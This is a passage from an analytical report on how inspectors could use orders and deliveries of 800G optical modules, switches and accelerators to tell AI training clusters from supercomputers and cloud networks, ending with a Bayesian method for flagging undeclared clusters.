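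Inference also needs more storage. A language model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed, known as the key-value cache, to avoid recalculating them for each new word. Long conversations produce large caches, and operators increasingly put them in separate storage racks, which need their own fast network links.

The extra CPUs alone would add relatively few modules. Suppose a cluster with 2,048 accelerators gains 1,024 ordinary servers with two CPUs each, or one added CPU per accelerator. If the new servers connect over copper with 3:1 oversubscription, they need about 171 modules for their first uplinks, or 2 percent of the 8,192 in the back-end network. With 400G fiber to each server and no oversubscription, they would need 1,536, or 19 percent. In either case, an analyst who saw the whole order would still recognize the back-end network.

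Separate orders are a bigger problem. An analyst who saw only the 480 front-end modules in Cisco's 576-GPU cluster would estimate 120 accelerators using the usual back-end ratio, or 2,880 servers using the ordinary front-end ratio. The network actually connects 144 servers with four GPUs each. Mistaking this order for a back-end network would do little harm if an inspector were looking for undeclared clusters, because it would still lead to an AI cluster.

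A false alarm is more likely when the agents run far from the accelerators. A bank might rent access to a model over the internet and run its agents on thousands of ordinary servers in its own data center. Its new network would count as AI-driven demand, even though the building would contain no AI cluster.

In 2025, Dell'Oro Group forecast that the additional front-end business from AI would grow by more than 40 percent a year from 2024 to 2029, or more than fivefold over the period. The firm then emphasized links that bring data to AI servers. The 2026 forecast puts more weight on ordinary servers and storage, so the newer demand is less closely tied to places with accelerators.

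Some of this growth involves equipment slower than 800G. One example from the November call was an Asian network services company that chose Arista's 100G and 400G equipment as the front end for its future AI systems. A search for 800G orders would miss that purchase. A slower front end may be enough for an ordinary company with a modest number of AI servers.

### Why Arista stopped separating the two networks

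Arista used to give a separate sales target for back-end networks. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), which covers the second quarter of 2025, lists the company's targets for that year as $750 million in back-end sales and more than $1.5 billion for AI networks as a whole. If Arista met both targets exactly, about half of its AI sales were for front-end networks. An analyst who treated the larger figure as back-end sales would have overestimated them by a factor of two.

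Ullal warned on the same call that the two would become "increasingly difficult to parse" because training and inference were spreading over more machines, which brought the front-end and back-end networks closer together. By the next quarter, Arista was describing its progress toward a single $1.5 billion target for both, according to AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Arista Networks Inc Earnings Call* (2025).

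In February 2026 Ullal explained the change more fully. Arista had at first counted only back-end networks as AI, "just to be pure about it". It now also counts front-end networks that connect to GPU clusters, because customers increasingly buy Ethernet for the whole system. The broader definition also raises the AI figure Arista gives investors, although Ullal didn't offer that as a reason.

Arista still distinguishes between front-end and back-end networks when it discusses demand. On the November call, Ullal described spending on them as alternating like a sine wave, with back-end spending now ahead and front-end due to follow. But Arista doesn't split its published AI target between the two, and in August Ullal said the year's final AI figure would depend partly on how much front-end AI equipment the company shipped.

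Dell'Oro Group still estimates separate totals for the market, but an inspector can't apply them to one supplier's customers. An inspector who asked Arista for its AI sales would get a figure that combines both networks. It would be more useful to ask for the switch models, quantities and delivery addresses, and compare them with the servers at each site.

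## Conventional supercomputers

The ratio of modules to servers is less useful for telling scientific supercomputers from AI clusters, because both connect thousands of accelerators with a fast network. The type of network is a better guide. Three of the five fastest machines in the November 2026 ranking of supercomputers by TOP500 (2026) use HPE's Slingshot network. Current versions of Slingshot need no 800G modules, and its buyers are nearly all research institutions and oil companies. Supercomputers with recent InfiniBand networks use the same switches and modules as AI clusters, and many of them are AI clusters.

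### What a simulation sends over the network

Suppose each processor in a weather simulation handles a block of 200 × 200 × 200 cells, and each cell has ten values of 8 bytes. Each of the block's six faces has 40,000 cells, so one exchange with the neighboring blocks takes

6 × 40,000 × 10 × 8 bytes = 19.2 megabytes.

A 200G link can send that in less than a millisecond. The training job described at the start moved about 35 gigabytes per accelerator at every step, roughly 1,800 times as much.

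A simulation may run many short steps, and it often has to sum a value from every processor before it can continue, for example to check whether a solution has converged. Each processor may contribute only 8 bytes to that sum, so extra bandwidth hardly speeds it up, and the buyer pays for low latency instead. Some simulations also need high bandwidth because every processor has to exchange data with every other.

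InfiniBand and Slingshot offer both, so they also suit AI training. The main difference is how much bandwidth the buyer needs per accelerator.

### How a dragonfly network saves fiber

Slingshot machines normally use a layout called a dragonfly, the network's default according to *Switch-Less Dragonfly on Wafers* (2024). *Ramanujan Graphs and the Spectral Gap of Supercomputing Topologies* (2019) explains that the dragonfly's inventors wanted high performance at low cost, so they used optical links for long distances and electrical links for short ones.

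1. The builder divides the switches into groups, each small enough to fit in a cabinet or a few neighboring ones.
2. Within a group, copper cables connect every switch directly to every other switch.
3. Fiber connects every group directly to every other group.

A packet normally crosses at most three links between switches: one to the switch in its own group that connects to the destination group, one to that group, and one to the destination switch. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) points out that a tree needs extra layers of switches at the top to do the same job. Those layers need a great deal of fiber.

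*Aurora* (2025), a paper on the machine of that name at Argonne National Laboratory, gives enough detail to estimate the saving. Aurora has 175 groups, of which 166 hold the computing nodes (servers) and the rest hold storage and services. Each group has 32 switches with 64 ports each. A computing group fills one cabinet, and all its internal cables are electrical.

A cabinet holds 64 nodes with eight network adapters each, or 512 adapters. Each switch therefore uses 16 ports for adapters and 31 for the other switches in its group, which leaves up to 17 for fiber links to other groups. If two links join each pair of groups, the machine needs

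(175 × 174 / 2) × 2 = 30,450 fiber links.

Nearly all of the other 170,000 or so links are copper, so fiber makes up about 15 percent of the total. A non-blocking tree would need at least one long link for each of the 84,992 adapters, nearly three times as many as this network has.

The saving reduces bandwidth between groups. On the same assumption, each group has 348 links to other groups for its 512 adapters, so the nodes can't all send to other groups at full speed. Many simulations can tolerate this because software can place neighboring regions in the same group.

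### Optics per accelerator

Three large scientific machines use far fewer 800G modules per accelerator than a current AI cluster. The table compares them with Cisco's design for 1,152 GPUs and with SAKURAONE, a Japanese machine that appears on the supercomputer list but was built mainly for AI.

| Machine | Nodes | Accelerators | Network | Link speed per accelerator | 800G modules per accelerator |
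|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 10,624 | 63,744 | Slingshot, dragonfly | 267G | None |
| El Capitan | 11,250 | 45,000 | Slingshot, dragonfly | 200G | None |
| JUPITER Booster | 5,884 | 23,536 | InfiniBand, Dragonfly+ | 200G | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 |
| SAKURAONE | 100 | 800 | Ethernet, two-layer tree | 400G | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Cisco's AI design | 288 | 1,152 | Ethernet, two-layer tree | 800G | 4 |

The figures for El Capitan and JUPITER come from the core counts in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which work out to 252 cores per accelerator for El Capitan and 204 for JUPITER. Both machines have four accelerators per node. All five networks use 64-port switches, so an analyst could not tell them apart by port count.

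El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses copper links inside groups and fiber links between them, as Aurora does, and its links also run at 200 gigabits per second. Aurora's 30,450 fiber links, counted at both ends, have the capacity of about 15,000 800G modules, or 0.24 per GPU. That is about a seventeenth of the figure for Cisco's AI design. HPE has announced a 400G version of Slingshot, so future machines may use 800G modules.

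JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is harder to estimate. It uses Dragonfly+, a variation in which the switches inside each group form a tree. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Slingshot Interconnect* (2020) describes an earlier InfiniBand machine with the same layout. Although JUPITER's accelerators connect at 200G, its InfiniBand generation, known as NDR, puts two 400G ports in each switch cage and takes twin-port 800G modules. If the links between groups have full bandwidth, they need

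23,536 × 200 / 800 = 5,884 links, or 11,768 modules.

That is half a module per accelerator. Also using fiber between the switches inside each group would double the count to about 23,500 modules. The earlier estimate of supercomputer demand was based on ten machines a year with 20,000 modules each. JUPITER is the fastest supercomputer in Europe, so assuming ten machines of that size every year looks generous.

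### Which supercomputers buy 800G

Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November TOP500 list are new, the fewest ever, so the June list still gives a good picture of the networks in use. The networks of the top 100 systems on the June list divide as follows. Companies include state-owned ones.

| Network | Systems | Run by companies | 800G modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand NDR | 49 | 29 | Usual in the switches |
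| Older InfiniBand | 12 | 9 | No |
| Slingshot | 26 | 5 | No |
| Other Ethernet | 7 | 7 | In some |
| Makers' own designs | 6 | 0 | Unlikely |

The operators of about half of the top 100 systems probably bought 800G modules, although only one system, SAKURAONE, has "800G" in its list entry. The 49 NDR systems are labeled with the speed of a single port, but their switches take modules that combine two ports. Just outside the top 100, a machine at the Japanese research institute RIKEN has the newer 800G version of InfiniBand.

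Going by the ownership figures, Slingshot is a good sign that a machine is for science. Four of the five company-run Slingshot systems belong to the oil companies Eni and ExxonMobil, and the fifth belongs to HPE itself. Companies run most of the NDR systems, and many of those companies are cloud providers or AI developers, so a place on the list is not evidence that a machine is for science. Microsoft has a machine at No. 7 with Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the translation company DeepL has one at No. 100.

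The best recent figures for all 500 systems come from organizations with an interest in the result. The InfiniBand Trade Association's *InfiniBand and RoCE Connect 71% of All TOP500 Supercomputers* counts 276 InfiniBand systems in November 2025. Nvidia reports that its networking products connected 376 systems in June 2026, most of them with InfiniBand.

Ethernet's share depends on whether Slingshot counts as Ethernet. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, 2025) counts it, which would raise Ethernet's total in the June top 100 from 7 systems to 33. An inspector who reads that a country's supercomputers "use Ethernet" needs to know which kind, because standard 800G Ethernet and Slingshot need different modules.

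The list also leaves out most AI clusters, whose owners have little reason to submit them. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity equals more than 15 million H100 chips. SAKURAONE's 800 H100s reach 33.95 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) on the TOP500 test. At that rate, matching the combined 19.57 exaflops of all 500 listed systems would take

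19,570 / 33.95 × 800 = about 461,000 H100s,

or 3 percent of 15 million. The comparison is rough because the test uses more precise arithmetic than AI training does. Still, the 3 percent includes company AI clusters and machines bought over many years, so it supports the earlier estimate that scientific supercomputers take less than 1 percent of 800G modules.

New supercomputers are also getting rarer compared with AI clusters. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record low number of new systems to AI data centers' demand for hardware. In most countries, an analyst could probably list the large scientific machines under construction and check an order against each one.

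### Machines for both science and AI

Many public research machines now contain the same GPUs as AI clusters. In November 2025, systems without accelerators made up 24.4 percent of the new entries on the TOP500 list but only 9.4 percent of the new entries' combined peak capacity (The Next Platform, 2025). The US Department of Energy's new Lux machine, which entered the latest list at No. 14, has AMD Instinct GPUs (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The department's NERSC computing center in California has chosen 800G InfiniBand for its next machine (InfiniBand Trade Association, *InfiniBand sets new record on June 2025 TOP500 list*).

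The Japanese company Sakura Internet offers its SAKURAONE cluster for both scientific computing and training large language models, with standard software for both, so its use may be hard to tell from the hardware. Each of its 100 servers has eight H100 GPUs, and each GPU has its own 400G adapter. The network has 16 leaf switches and 8 spine switches in a rail-optimized layout, in which matching GPUs in different servers share a leaf switch. Sakura considered a dragonfly layout but lacked the staff expertise to design and run one.

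Konishi's description allows an estimate of the modules:

- Each leaf switch connects 50 servers at 400G, which takes 25 twin-port 800G modules, or 400 for all 16 switches.
- To match that capacity, each leaf switch needs at least 25 links to the spine. That makes 400 links and 800 modules.

The total is 1,200 of the 800G modules if all the links use fiber. Sakura might instead install four links between each leaf and each spine switch to spread the traffic evenly, which would raise the total to 1,424. The GPU adapters would need another 800 modules at 400G. SAKURAONE is a small AI cluster, so an invoice with these quantities would look like an invoice for one.

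An analyst can use documents to settle what the hardware can't. A tender or technical paper may give the number of nodes and switches, from which the analyst can work out how many modules the machine should need. If Sakura had ordered 5,000 of the 800G modules for SAKURAONE, the machine would have no obvious use for about 3,600 of them. They might be for another of the company's machines, two of which are on the June list, but an inspector could ask specifically what those 3,600 were for.

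Public funding is weaker evidence. It makes it less likely that a machine is secret, at least from the government that paid for it, but it doesn't show what the machine is for. For example, Sakura announced a further investment of about 100 billion yen in 2024, with government support, to expand its AI computing.

A published user program is more useful because it shows who receives computing time and for which projects. But research and commercial AI can share a machine. Two public Japanese supercomputers, ABCI 3.0 and TSUBAME4.0, accept both industrial and academic users. Other sites can't publish their projects. El Capitan mainly serves the American nuclear weapons program, so outsiders know far more about its hardware than about the jobs it runs.

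The choice of accelerator is one check on a buyer's declared purpose. Besides its main speed test, TOP500 publishes results for a test that allows less precise arithmetic, closer to what AI uses. El Capitan is 9.6 times as fast on that test as on the main one, while a SoftBank machine with Nvidia B200 GPUs is 24.4 times as fast. Many simulations need the more precise arithmetic, so a laboratory that says it is buying for simulation but chooses chips like SoftBank's should be able to explain why.

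The distinction between science and AI may not matter for some agreements. A limit on large clusters would be easy to evade if it exempted any cluster that its owner called a supercomputer. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on the public supercomputer Alps. Alps has about 10,400 Nvidia accelerators and a Slingshot network. Inspectors searching for 800G modules would probably have missed its main network, so they would need to find such machines through their chips, power use or public records.

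### CPU-based and older machines

Supercomputers without accelerators are easier to recognize when the invoice includes the servers. MareNostrum 5 in Spain has a section with only CPUs, and its NDR InfiniBand network could use the same 800G switch modules as an AI cluster. An invoice that included the servers would list no GPUs and no flat-top 800G modules for GPU servers. If the servers came from another supplier, the switch modules alone might look like part of an AI network.

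Published descriptions can wrongly suggest that a machine has no accelerators. The entry for one South Korean system on the June list almost certainly omits its GPUs. It shows 36,720 processor cores and no accelerator, yet the system reaches 69 petaflops, while the MareNostrum section uses 725,760 cores to reach 40 petaflops.

Some CPU-based machines don't use standard network equipment. Fugaku in Japan uses Tofu, a network designed for it by its maker, Fujitsu, and only about a quarter of the links are optical. China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the list, also has its own network. An 800G order from either site would more likely be for storage, outside connections or a new machine.

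Twelve of the top 100 supercomputers use older InfiniBand, from before NDR, and their switches can't take 800G modules. If one of these sites places a large 800G order, the analyst can rule out spare parts for the existing network and look for a new project.

But a machine without accelerators may still be useful for AI. LineShine, for example, has 45,360 processors, and its developers describe it as a combined system for scientific computing and AI. On the TOP500 test that uses lower-precision arithmetic, it reaches 7.92 exaflops, the same as JUPITER, which has 23,536 Nvidia accelerators. The test is only a rough guide to training speed, but a machine of that size would deserve an inspector's attention even if its purchase records listed no GPUs.

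## Order timing and order size

Purchase records also show when a buyer took delivery and how much it bought. A new AI cluster tends to need thousands of modules within a few months, at about the same time as its accelerators. Cloud companies and carriers usually spread their purchases out more. This difference was only weak evidence in 2026, because shortages and multi-year supply deals had made order dates a less reliable guide to when modules were used.

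### The usual timing of each buyer

An AI company wants its network ready when the accelerators arrive, because late optical modules may leave those much more expensive chips idle. LightCounting, cited in Lightwave, expects optics to account for 3.1 percent of the top five cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, so getting modules a few months early ties up little money.

Nvidia said in October 2024 that it and the AI company xAI had built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, in 122 days. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Most of the optical modules presumably reached the site within those four months, though xAI may have ordered them long before.

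Other clusters grow in stages. In a two-layer network, an operator who starts with half the servers needs about half the modules but all the spine switches, because every leaf switch connects to every spine switch. A full set of spine switches with only half the optics may therefore be the first stage of a larger cluster.

Cloud operators upgrade their front-end networks in stages, but their orders aren't always steady. One large Arista customer concentrated on its front end in 2026, and an analyst who saw only its purchases from that year could mistake a periodic refresh for a new site.

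Carriers plan their spending by the year and often buy through tenders. IEEE ComSoc reports that telecom operators' total capital spending should be flat or 1 percent lower in 2026. AT&T and Comcast raised theirs by 16 and 20 percent in the second quarter, but both are spending more on broadband access, which mostly uses slower equipment. If a carrier with a flat budget suddenly orders thousands of 800G modules, the modules are probably for a separate project, such as the AI data center that Deutsche Telekom opened in February.

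A carrier's big contracts may also involve no modules. Verizon has a deal worth more than $1 billion to provide Google with dark fiber, which is fiber without the equipment that sends light through it. Google would normally supply that equipment, so the modules would appear in Google's purchase records instead of Verizon's.

Scientific supercomputers are the easiest to anticipate. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, signed the contract for JUPITER in October 2023, and the machine entered the TOP500 list in June 2025. The US Department of Energy announced Doudna, the next machine at its NERSC center, in May 2025 and planned to start it in 2026. Unless the machine is classified, a laboratory that says its modules are for a new supercomputer should usually be able to point to an award like these.

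### Order, delivery and installation dates

| Date | Where an analyst may find it | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Contract, purchase order or award notice | When the buyer committed to the purchase |
| Delivery | Invoice, delivery note or customs entry | The earliest the buyer could use the equipment |
| Installation | Site visit or operator's announcement | When the network could start carrying traffic |

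Analysts most often see a date close to delivery, because suppliers commonly invoice when they ship. The order date may appear on the same invoice, but it's often only in the contract. Purchase records rarely include installation dates, so for a hidden site, an inspector would have to estimate the installation date from other evidence, such as a rise in power use.

A customs entry gives the date goods crossed a border, possibly on their way to a distributor's warehouse. Researchers outside government may not see even that date. Public American import data come mainly from ship manifests, but transceivers are light and valuable, so they usually travel by air.

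Comparing the order date of one purchase with the delivery date of another can hide a connection between them. Suppose a buyer orders modules in January that arrive in October, and accelerators in June that arrive in November. The orders are five months apart and the deliveries one month apart. An analyst who compared the January order with the November delivery would see a ten-month gap and might conclude that the purchases were unrelated.

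Company accounts date a sale from when the supplier counts it as revenue, which can be well after delivery, for instance if the customer is still testing the equipment. Dell'Oro Group ranked Arista third in Ethernet switch sales for AI back-end networks in the first quarter of 2026, but said Arista had deferred a significant portion of its AI revenue. With that revenue included, Arista would have been very close to the two leaders, Celestica and Nvidia. An inspector who relied on reported revenue would date some of those switches a quarter or more too late.

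### The InfiniBand surge of early 2026

Nvidia sells both accelerators and InfiniBand switches, so a new accelerator can raise sales of both. InfiniBand switch sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, presumably from a year earlier, as 800G switches shipped with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators. This seems to support using accelerator launches to identify orders for new AI clusters.

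Dell'Oro Group's explanation makes the link much less useful. Sameh Boujelbene of the firm believes that upgrades at existing sites accounted for a significant portion of the demand and that new sites may have contributed some of the growth, but the firm gave no percentages. A buyer who orders InfiniBand switches soon after a launch may therefore be upgrading a cluster that inspectors already know about.

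Inspectors should still follow up on upgrades. An upgrade can greatly increase the capacity of a declared site, and it may free the old switches, modules and accelerators for use elsewhere. If the owner moves them to an undeclared building, manufacturers' sales records won't show the move. Inspectors could ask what happened to the old equipment and check the serial numbers of anything the owner says is in storage.

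Launches also happen too often for their timing to identify individual orders. Nvidia now introduces a new generation of accelerators about once a year, so if a network order can come up to six months before or after the related launch, every date fits some launch. Ethernet back-end sales more than doubled in the same quarter too, and those switches connect accelerators from several makers.

Matching modules to a particular delivery of accelerators is far more informative. If a buyer receives 500 accelerators in March and 2,000 modules between February and April, the timing supports the usual ratio of four modules per accelerator. If the same 2,000 modules arrived two years after the accelerators, they would more likely be for an upgrade or something unrelated.

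### How shortages blur the timing

Demand for high-speed data-center optics was about 30 percent above supply in August 2026, according to LightCounting's figures in IEEE ComSoc. The main bottleneck was indium phosphide lasers, and the machines for producing that material were on back order. Earlier in the year, LightCounting had expected the shortage to ease by mid-2026.

A gap of that size soon produces long delays. Suppose a supplier can make 1,000 modules a month but receives orders for 1,300. After a year it has a backlog of

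12 × 300 = 3,600 modules.

A new order then waits an extra 3.6 months if the supplier serves everyone in turn. In practice, large customers may get priority and everyone else may wait longer.

Shortages also break up deliveries. If demand exceeds supply by 30 percent, supply covers 1/1.3, or 77 percent, of demand. A buyer who wants 8,000 modules for one cluster might receive about 6,150 on time and the rest over the following months. In delivery records, those later batches could look like the staged upgrade of a cloud network.

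Buyers have responded by using more suppliers. LightCounting says cloud companies are moving from two or three optics suppliers to between five and seven. An order for 8,000 modules might become five orders of 1,600, each with its own delivery date. An inspector with one supplier's records would see a fifth of the purchase and could estimate 400 accelerators instead of 2,000.

Some orders may not represent real demand. When goods are scarce, buyers may order the same quantity from two suppliers and cancel one order, or buy extra for stock. LightCounting observes in Lightwave that demand tends to drop when shortages end, as would be expected if buyers had done this. Deliveries are therefore safer evidence than orders for estimating how much capacity a buyer could have built.

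### Long-term supply deals

Large buyers increasingly reserve optics years ahead. In November 2026 Applied Optoelectronics (AOI), a small American maker of lasers and transceivers, announced a deal with an unnamed hyperscaler that runs from December 2026 to December 2030. According to IEEE ComSoc's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes*, the customer committed to buying at least $2.2 billion of products:

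- about $1.5 billion of 800G transceivers in 2027
- about $0.7 billion of laser diodes in 2028 and 2029

The deal lasts four years, but the announced minimum for transceivers covers only one year. AOI also says the two companies' long-term discussions involve more than $10 billion, but it doesn't guarantee that amount. Sales above the minimum depend on further commitments and on AOI's ability to expand production. Delays in qualifying the products or getting components could reduce volumes.

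AOI needs to expand substantially. Its data-center optics brought in $81 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026), or $324 million a year at that rate. The 2027 transceiver commitment alone is more than four and a half times that annual figure. The customer put up no capital for the expansion, so AOI bears most of the risk. The customer's promise to buy the modules doesn't guarantee that they will arrive on schedule.

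$1.5 billion would buy 3 million to 3.75 million modules at $400 to $500 each, enough for at least 750,000 accelerators if each uses four. But AOI didn't disclose the type of module, its reach or where the customer will use it. The modules could go to dozens of sites, and some could be for front-end networks or links between buildings.

A reported Google order also covers far more than one cluster. Wallstreetcn's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* reports that in April 2026 Google ordered 12 million optical modules for three generations of its own AI chips, with Innolight supplying 60 percent and Eoptolink the rest. The article cites no source for the order. The modules are near-packaged optics, which sit on the circuit board close to the chip, so they wouldn't appear in a search for pluggable 800G modules. If the report is accurate, Google chose its suppliers well before it needed much of the equipment.

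These deals limit what an analyst can infer from order size. An order for a few hundred modules could be for almost any large network. An order for thousands or tens of thousands could be for a single AI cluster, a large front-end upgrade or a major supercomputer. An order for millions is probably for a company's whole construction program, and the analyst has to break it down by delivery address.

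The exact quantity can help a little in identifying what an order is for. A round number such as 8,000 may be for stock or part of a supply deal. An order for 4,608 modules matches Cisco's published design for 1,152 GPUs and is unlikely to be for anything else. Buyers usually add spares, though, so few orders will match a design exactly.

Companies without long-term deals may have to wait much longer. Dell'Oro Group found that in the third quarter of 2026, major suppliers of optical transport equipment were quoting delivery dates into 2028. Jimmy Yu, a vice president at the firm, believes suppliers would have more than doubled their revenue from cloud companies if they had been able to meet demand.

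IEEE ComSoc expects carriers to have more trouble getting coherent equipment than the large cloud companies, which can afford to reserve supply early. A carrier that orders equipment with its 2026 budget might receive it in 2028, together with equipment ordered with its 2027 budget. Someone who saw only the deliveries could mistake two ordinary annual purchases for one unusually large project.

These waits could make a small hidden buyer easier to find. Such a buyer can't easily sign a public supply deal, so it may have to order far ahead, pay a broker or buy from several resellers. Each option gives more people a chance to notice. A state that can direct supplies from its own manufacturers wouldn't have this problem.

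### The American plan to bar new Chinese modules

On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to ban imports of new Chinese-made transceivers. Its sources said the agency wanted the ban to take effect by the end of the year (Tom's Hardware, *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*). *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) cited three industry officials who said the administration was still weighing the idea. The same week, *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) suggested that it might be time to stock up.

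The FCC had not announced a transceiver ban by September 2, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), and the adoption of one does not appear to have been reported by early December. Articles in September suggested that the risk of a ban had passed. Kwon's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (2026) and Lee and Cheng's *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (2026) both reported that the FCC's final equipment rules left out Chinese transceivers.

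Those rules are poor evidence about the plan Reuters described. The FCC adopted them on July 22, almost two weeks before the Reuters report, in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). The order restricts devices containing certain electronic components from companies on the FCC's Covered List, which names equipment and suppliers the US government considers a security risk. The FCC declined to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's control, but kept the option open.

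According to CFi.CN's *FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (2026), the July rules took effect on October 13 and might still cover some chips inside Chinese modules. Wallstreetcn reports that the list doesn't include Innolight or Eoptolink. A separate ban on their new modules therefore remains possible, so a cautious buyer could still have reason to order early.

How a ban would affect order timing depends partly on which transceivers count as "new". Arnold & Porter expects any ban to work through the FCC's Covered List. When the FCC added foreign-made robots to that list, it exempted models it had already authorized. If it did the same for transceivers, companies could keep importing existing 800G models. But Cignal AI thinks revised and cheaper versions of 800G modules would count as new. TrendForce, cited in the electronics trade publication I-Connect007, said it was also unclear whether buyers would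 get a transition period.

Cignal AI doubted that the ban would last and left its market forecast unchanged. It's unclear how many companies bought early. Optics were already scarce, so few could have obtained large extra quantities at short notice.

A buyer under investigation might still cite the plan to explain an order, and an inspector can check that explanation. The order should date from after August 4, unless the buyer had earlier warning, and it should be for Chinese modules going to the United States. Chinese-headquartered suppliers have roughly 60 percent of data-center optics revenue, so many American orders would meet those conditions by chance. Most orders for coherent 800G modules would not, because the main suppliers are outside China.

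The best way to check whether a company bought modules as a precaution is to look in its warehouse. The modules should still be there, or the company should have records of where it installed them. A company can also stockpile modules without a matching delivery of switches and accelerators.

### Eight thousand modules in one month or over two years

Suppose a company receives 8,000 short-range 800G modules, and the analyst doesn't know what they are for. They could connect a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, at four modules per accelerator, or provide two layers of uplinks for about 24,000 ordinary servers.

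If all 8,000 modules arrive in one month, a new AI cluster becomes more likely. The buyer could put 2,000 accelerators into 28 racks drawing about 4 megawatts in total. Fitting 8,000 modules into a cloud network at once would involve hundreds of racks, and an operator would have little reason to take them all so early. But the modules could also be for a supercomputer or a distributor's stock, or a supplier could have shipped several months of delayed orders at once.

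If the modules arrive over two years, the average is 333 a month. That would cover two layers of uplinks for about 1,000 more ordinary servers each month, which looks like a staged front-end upgrade. It could also supply 83 accelerators a month, but few companies would build a single training cluster that slowly, since the first accelerators would be two years old when the last ones arrived.

This example uses invented percentages to show how far the pattern might change an analyst's estimate. It assumes that an order of this size is equally likely to be for an AI back-end network or for something else.

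| Delivery pattern | Share of AI back-end orders | Share of other orders | Resulting chance of AI back-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, normal supply | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Two years, normal supply | 15% | 45% | 25% |
| One month, shortage | 25% | 15% | 63% |
| Two years, shortage | 25% | 40% | 38% |

In a shortage, AI buyers receive more of their modules in batches, and other buyers sometimes receive several delayed orders together, so both delivery patterns become weaker evidence. An analyst can still partly tell the buyers apart by finding the original orders. A single order for 8,000 modules delivered in 24 parts is more suspicious than 24 separate monthly orders, unless the single order was part of a long-term supply deal.

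The equipment that arrives with the modules is better evidence than the order pattern alone. If about 100 switches and 2,000 accelerators reach the same address within a few months of the modules, that strongly suggests an AI back-end network, and the percentages add little. A staged upgrade becomes much more plausible if the monthly batches go to different data centers that the company has declared.

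A buyer can also fake a slow ordering pattern cheaply. Eight thousand modules at $500 each cost $4 million. If the buyer collects them evenly over two years, each one is held for a year on average, which costs about $400,000 at 10 percent interest. The 2,000 accelerators might cost $80 million, but the buyer can take delivery of those at the end. An analyst should therefore add up all the modules delivered to each address over at least two years before treating small, regular deliveries as evidence against an AI back-end network.

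## Weighing the features together on sample orders

Reach, shape, switches and timing together can show that an order is probably for an AI back-end network, but not that anyone is hiding it, because a declared cluster uses the same parts. An analyst therefore has to estimate separately how likely the order is to be for an AI back-end network and how likely that network is to be undeclared.

### The procedure

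1. Assemble the order. Add up everything the buyer and its related companies received at each address over at least two years, and note what is missing, such as servers from another supplier.
2. Set a base rate for this buyer. Count comparable orders rather than modules, and start with the buyer's known projects.
3. Check reach. Set coherent modules aside and find out where their links end. Keep the short-range modules for the next steps.
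4. Check shape. Flat-top 800G modules in a plausible ratio to finned ones are strong evidence of accelerators, while their absence is only weak evidence against.
5. Check the switches. Work out how many accelerators they could connect, then divide the modules by the servers they will serve.
6. Check timing. Compare the delivery dates with those of any accelerators that went to the same address.
7. Compare the result with declared facilities. Subtract the modules those facilities need for construction, upgrades and spares, and look for an ordinary explanation for the rest.

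An analyst can check reach, shape and switches with little more than an invoice and some data sheets. If a declared cluster of the right size has yet to receive its network, the analyst can start with the last step and may not need the others.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar comparison for chips, using supply-chain records to check that mandatory reports cover all the relevant hardware. It argues that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

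A public list of data centers is a poor substitute for declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the large facilities Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Most of the other chips are presumably in ordinary data centers that nobody has cataloged, so a delivery to an unlisted site isn't suspicious in itself.

### From a base rate to a probability

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with the result of a test. In terms of odds, it is

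odds after the test = odds before × (share of hidden clusters the test flags / share of other orders it flags).

Suppose that 1 in 100 unexplained large orders is for a hidden cluster, and that a test flags 90 percent of those orders and 5 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are for hidden clusters, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. The chance that a flagged order is for a hidden cluster is

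90 / (90 + 495) = 15 percent.

The test classifies about 95 percent of orders correctly, yet most of the orders it flags are innocent because innocent orders are so much more common. A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag 81 of the 90 hidden clusters and about 25 of the 495 innocent orders. An order flagged by both tests would then have an 81 in 106 chance, or about 77 percent, of being a hidden cluster.

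The base rate matters as much as the tests do. The last column of this table assumes the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, which is more realistic.

| Base rate | After one positive result | After two independent results | After two overlapping results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 24% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% | 26% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% | 79% |

Nobody has measured the base rate for optics. The nearest evidence is about chips: Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of American export controls through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. Undeclared purchases can evidently be a large part of a country's total, but the top of the range is more than five times the bottom, and evading export controls differs from hiding a cluster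 from treaty inspectors. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with several base rates and see whether the conclusion changes.

The catch rate is uncertain too, because a buyer who knows the test can alter its purchases.

### Why reach, shape and switches overlap

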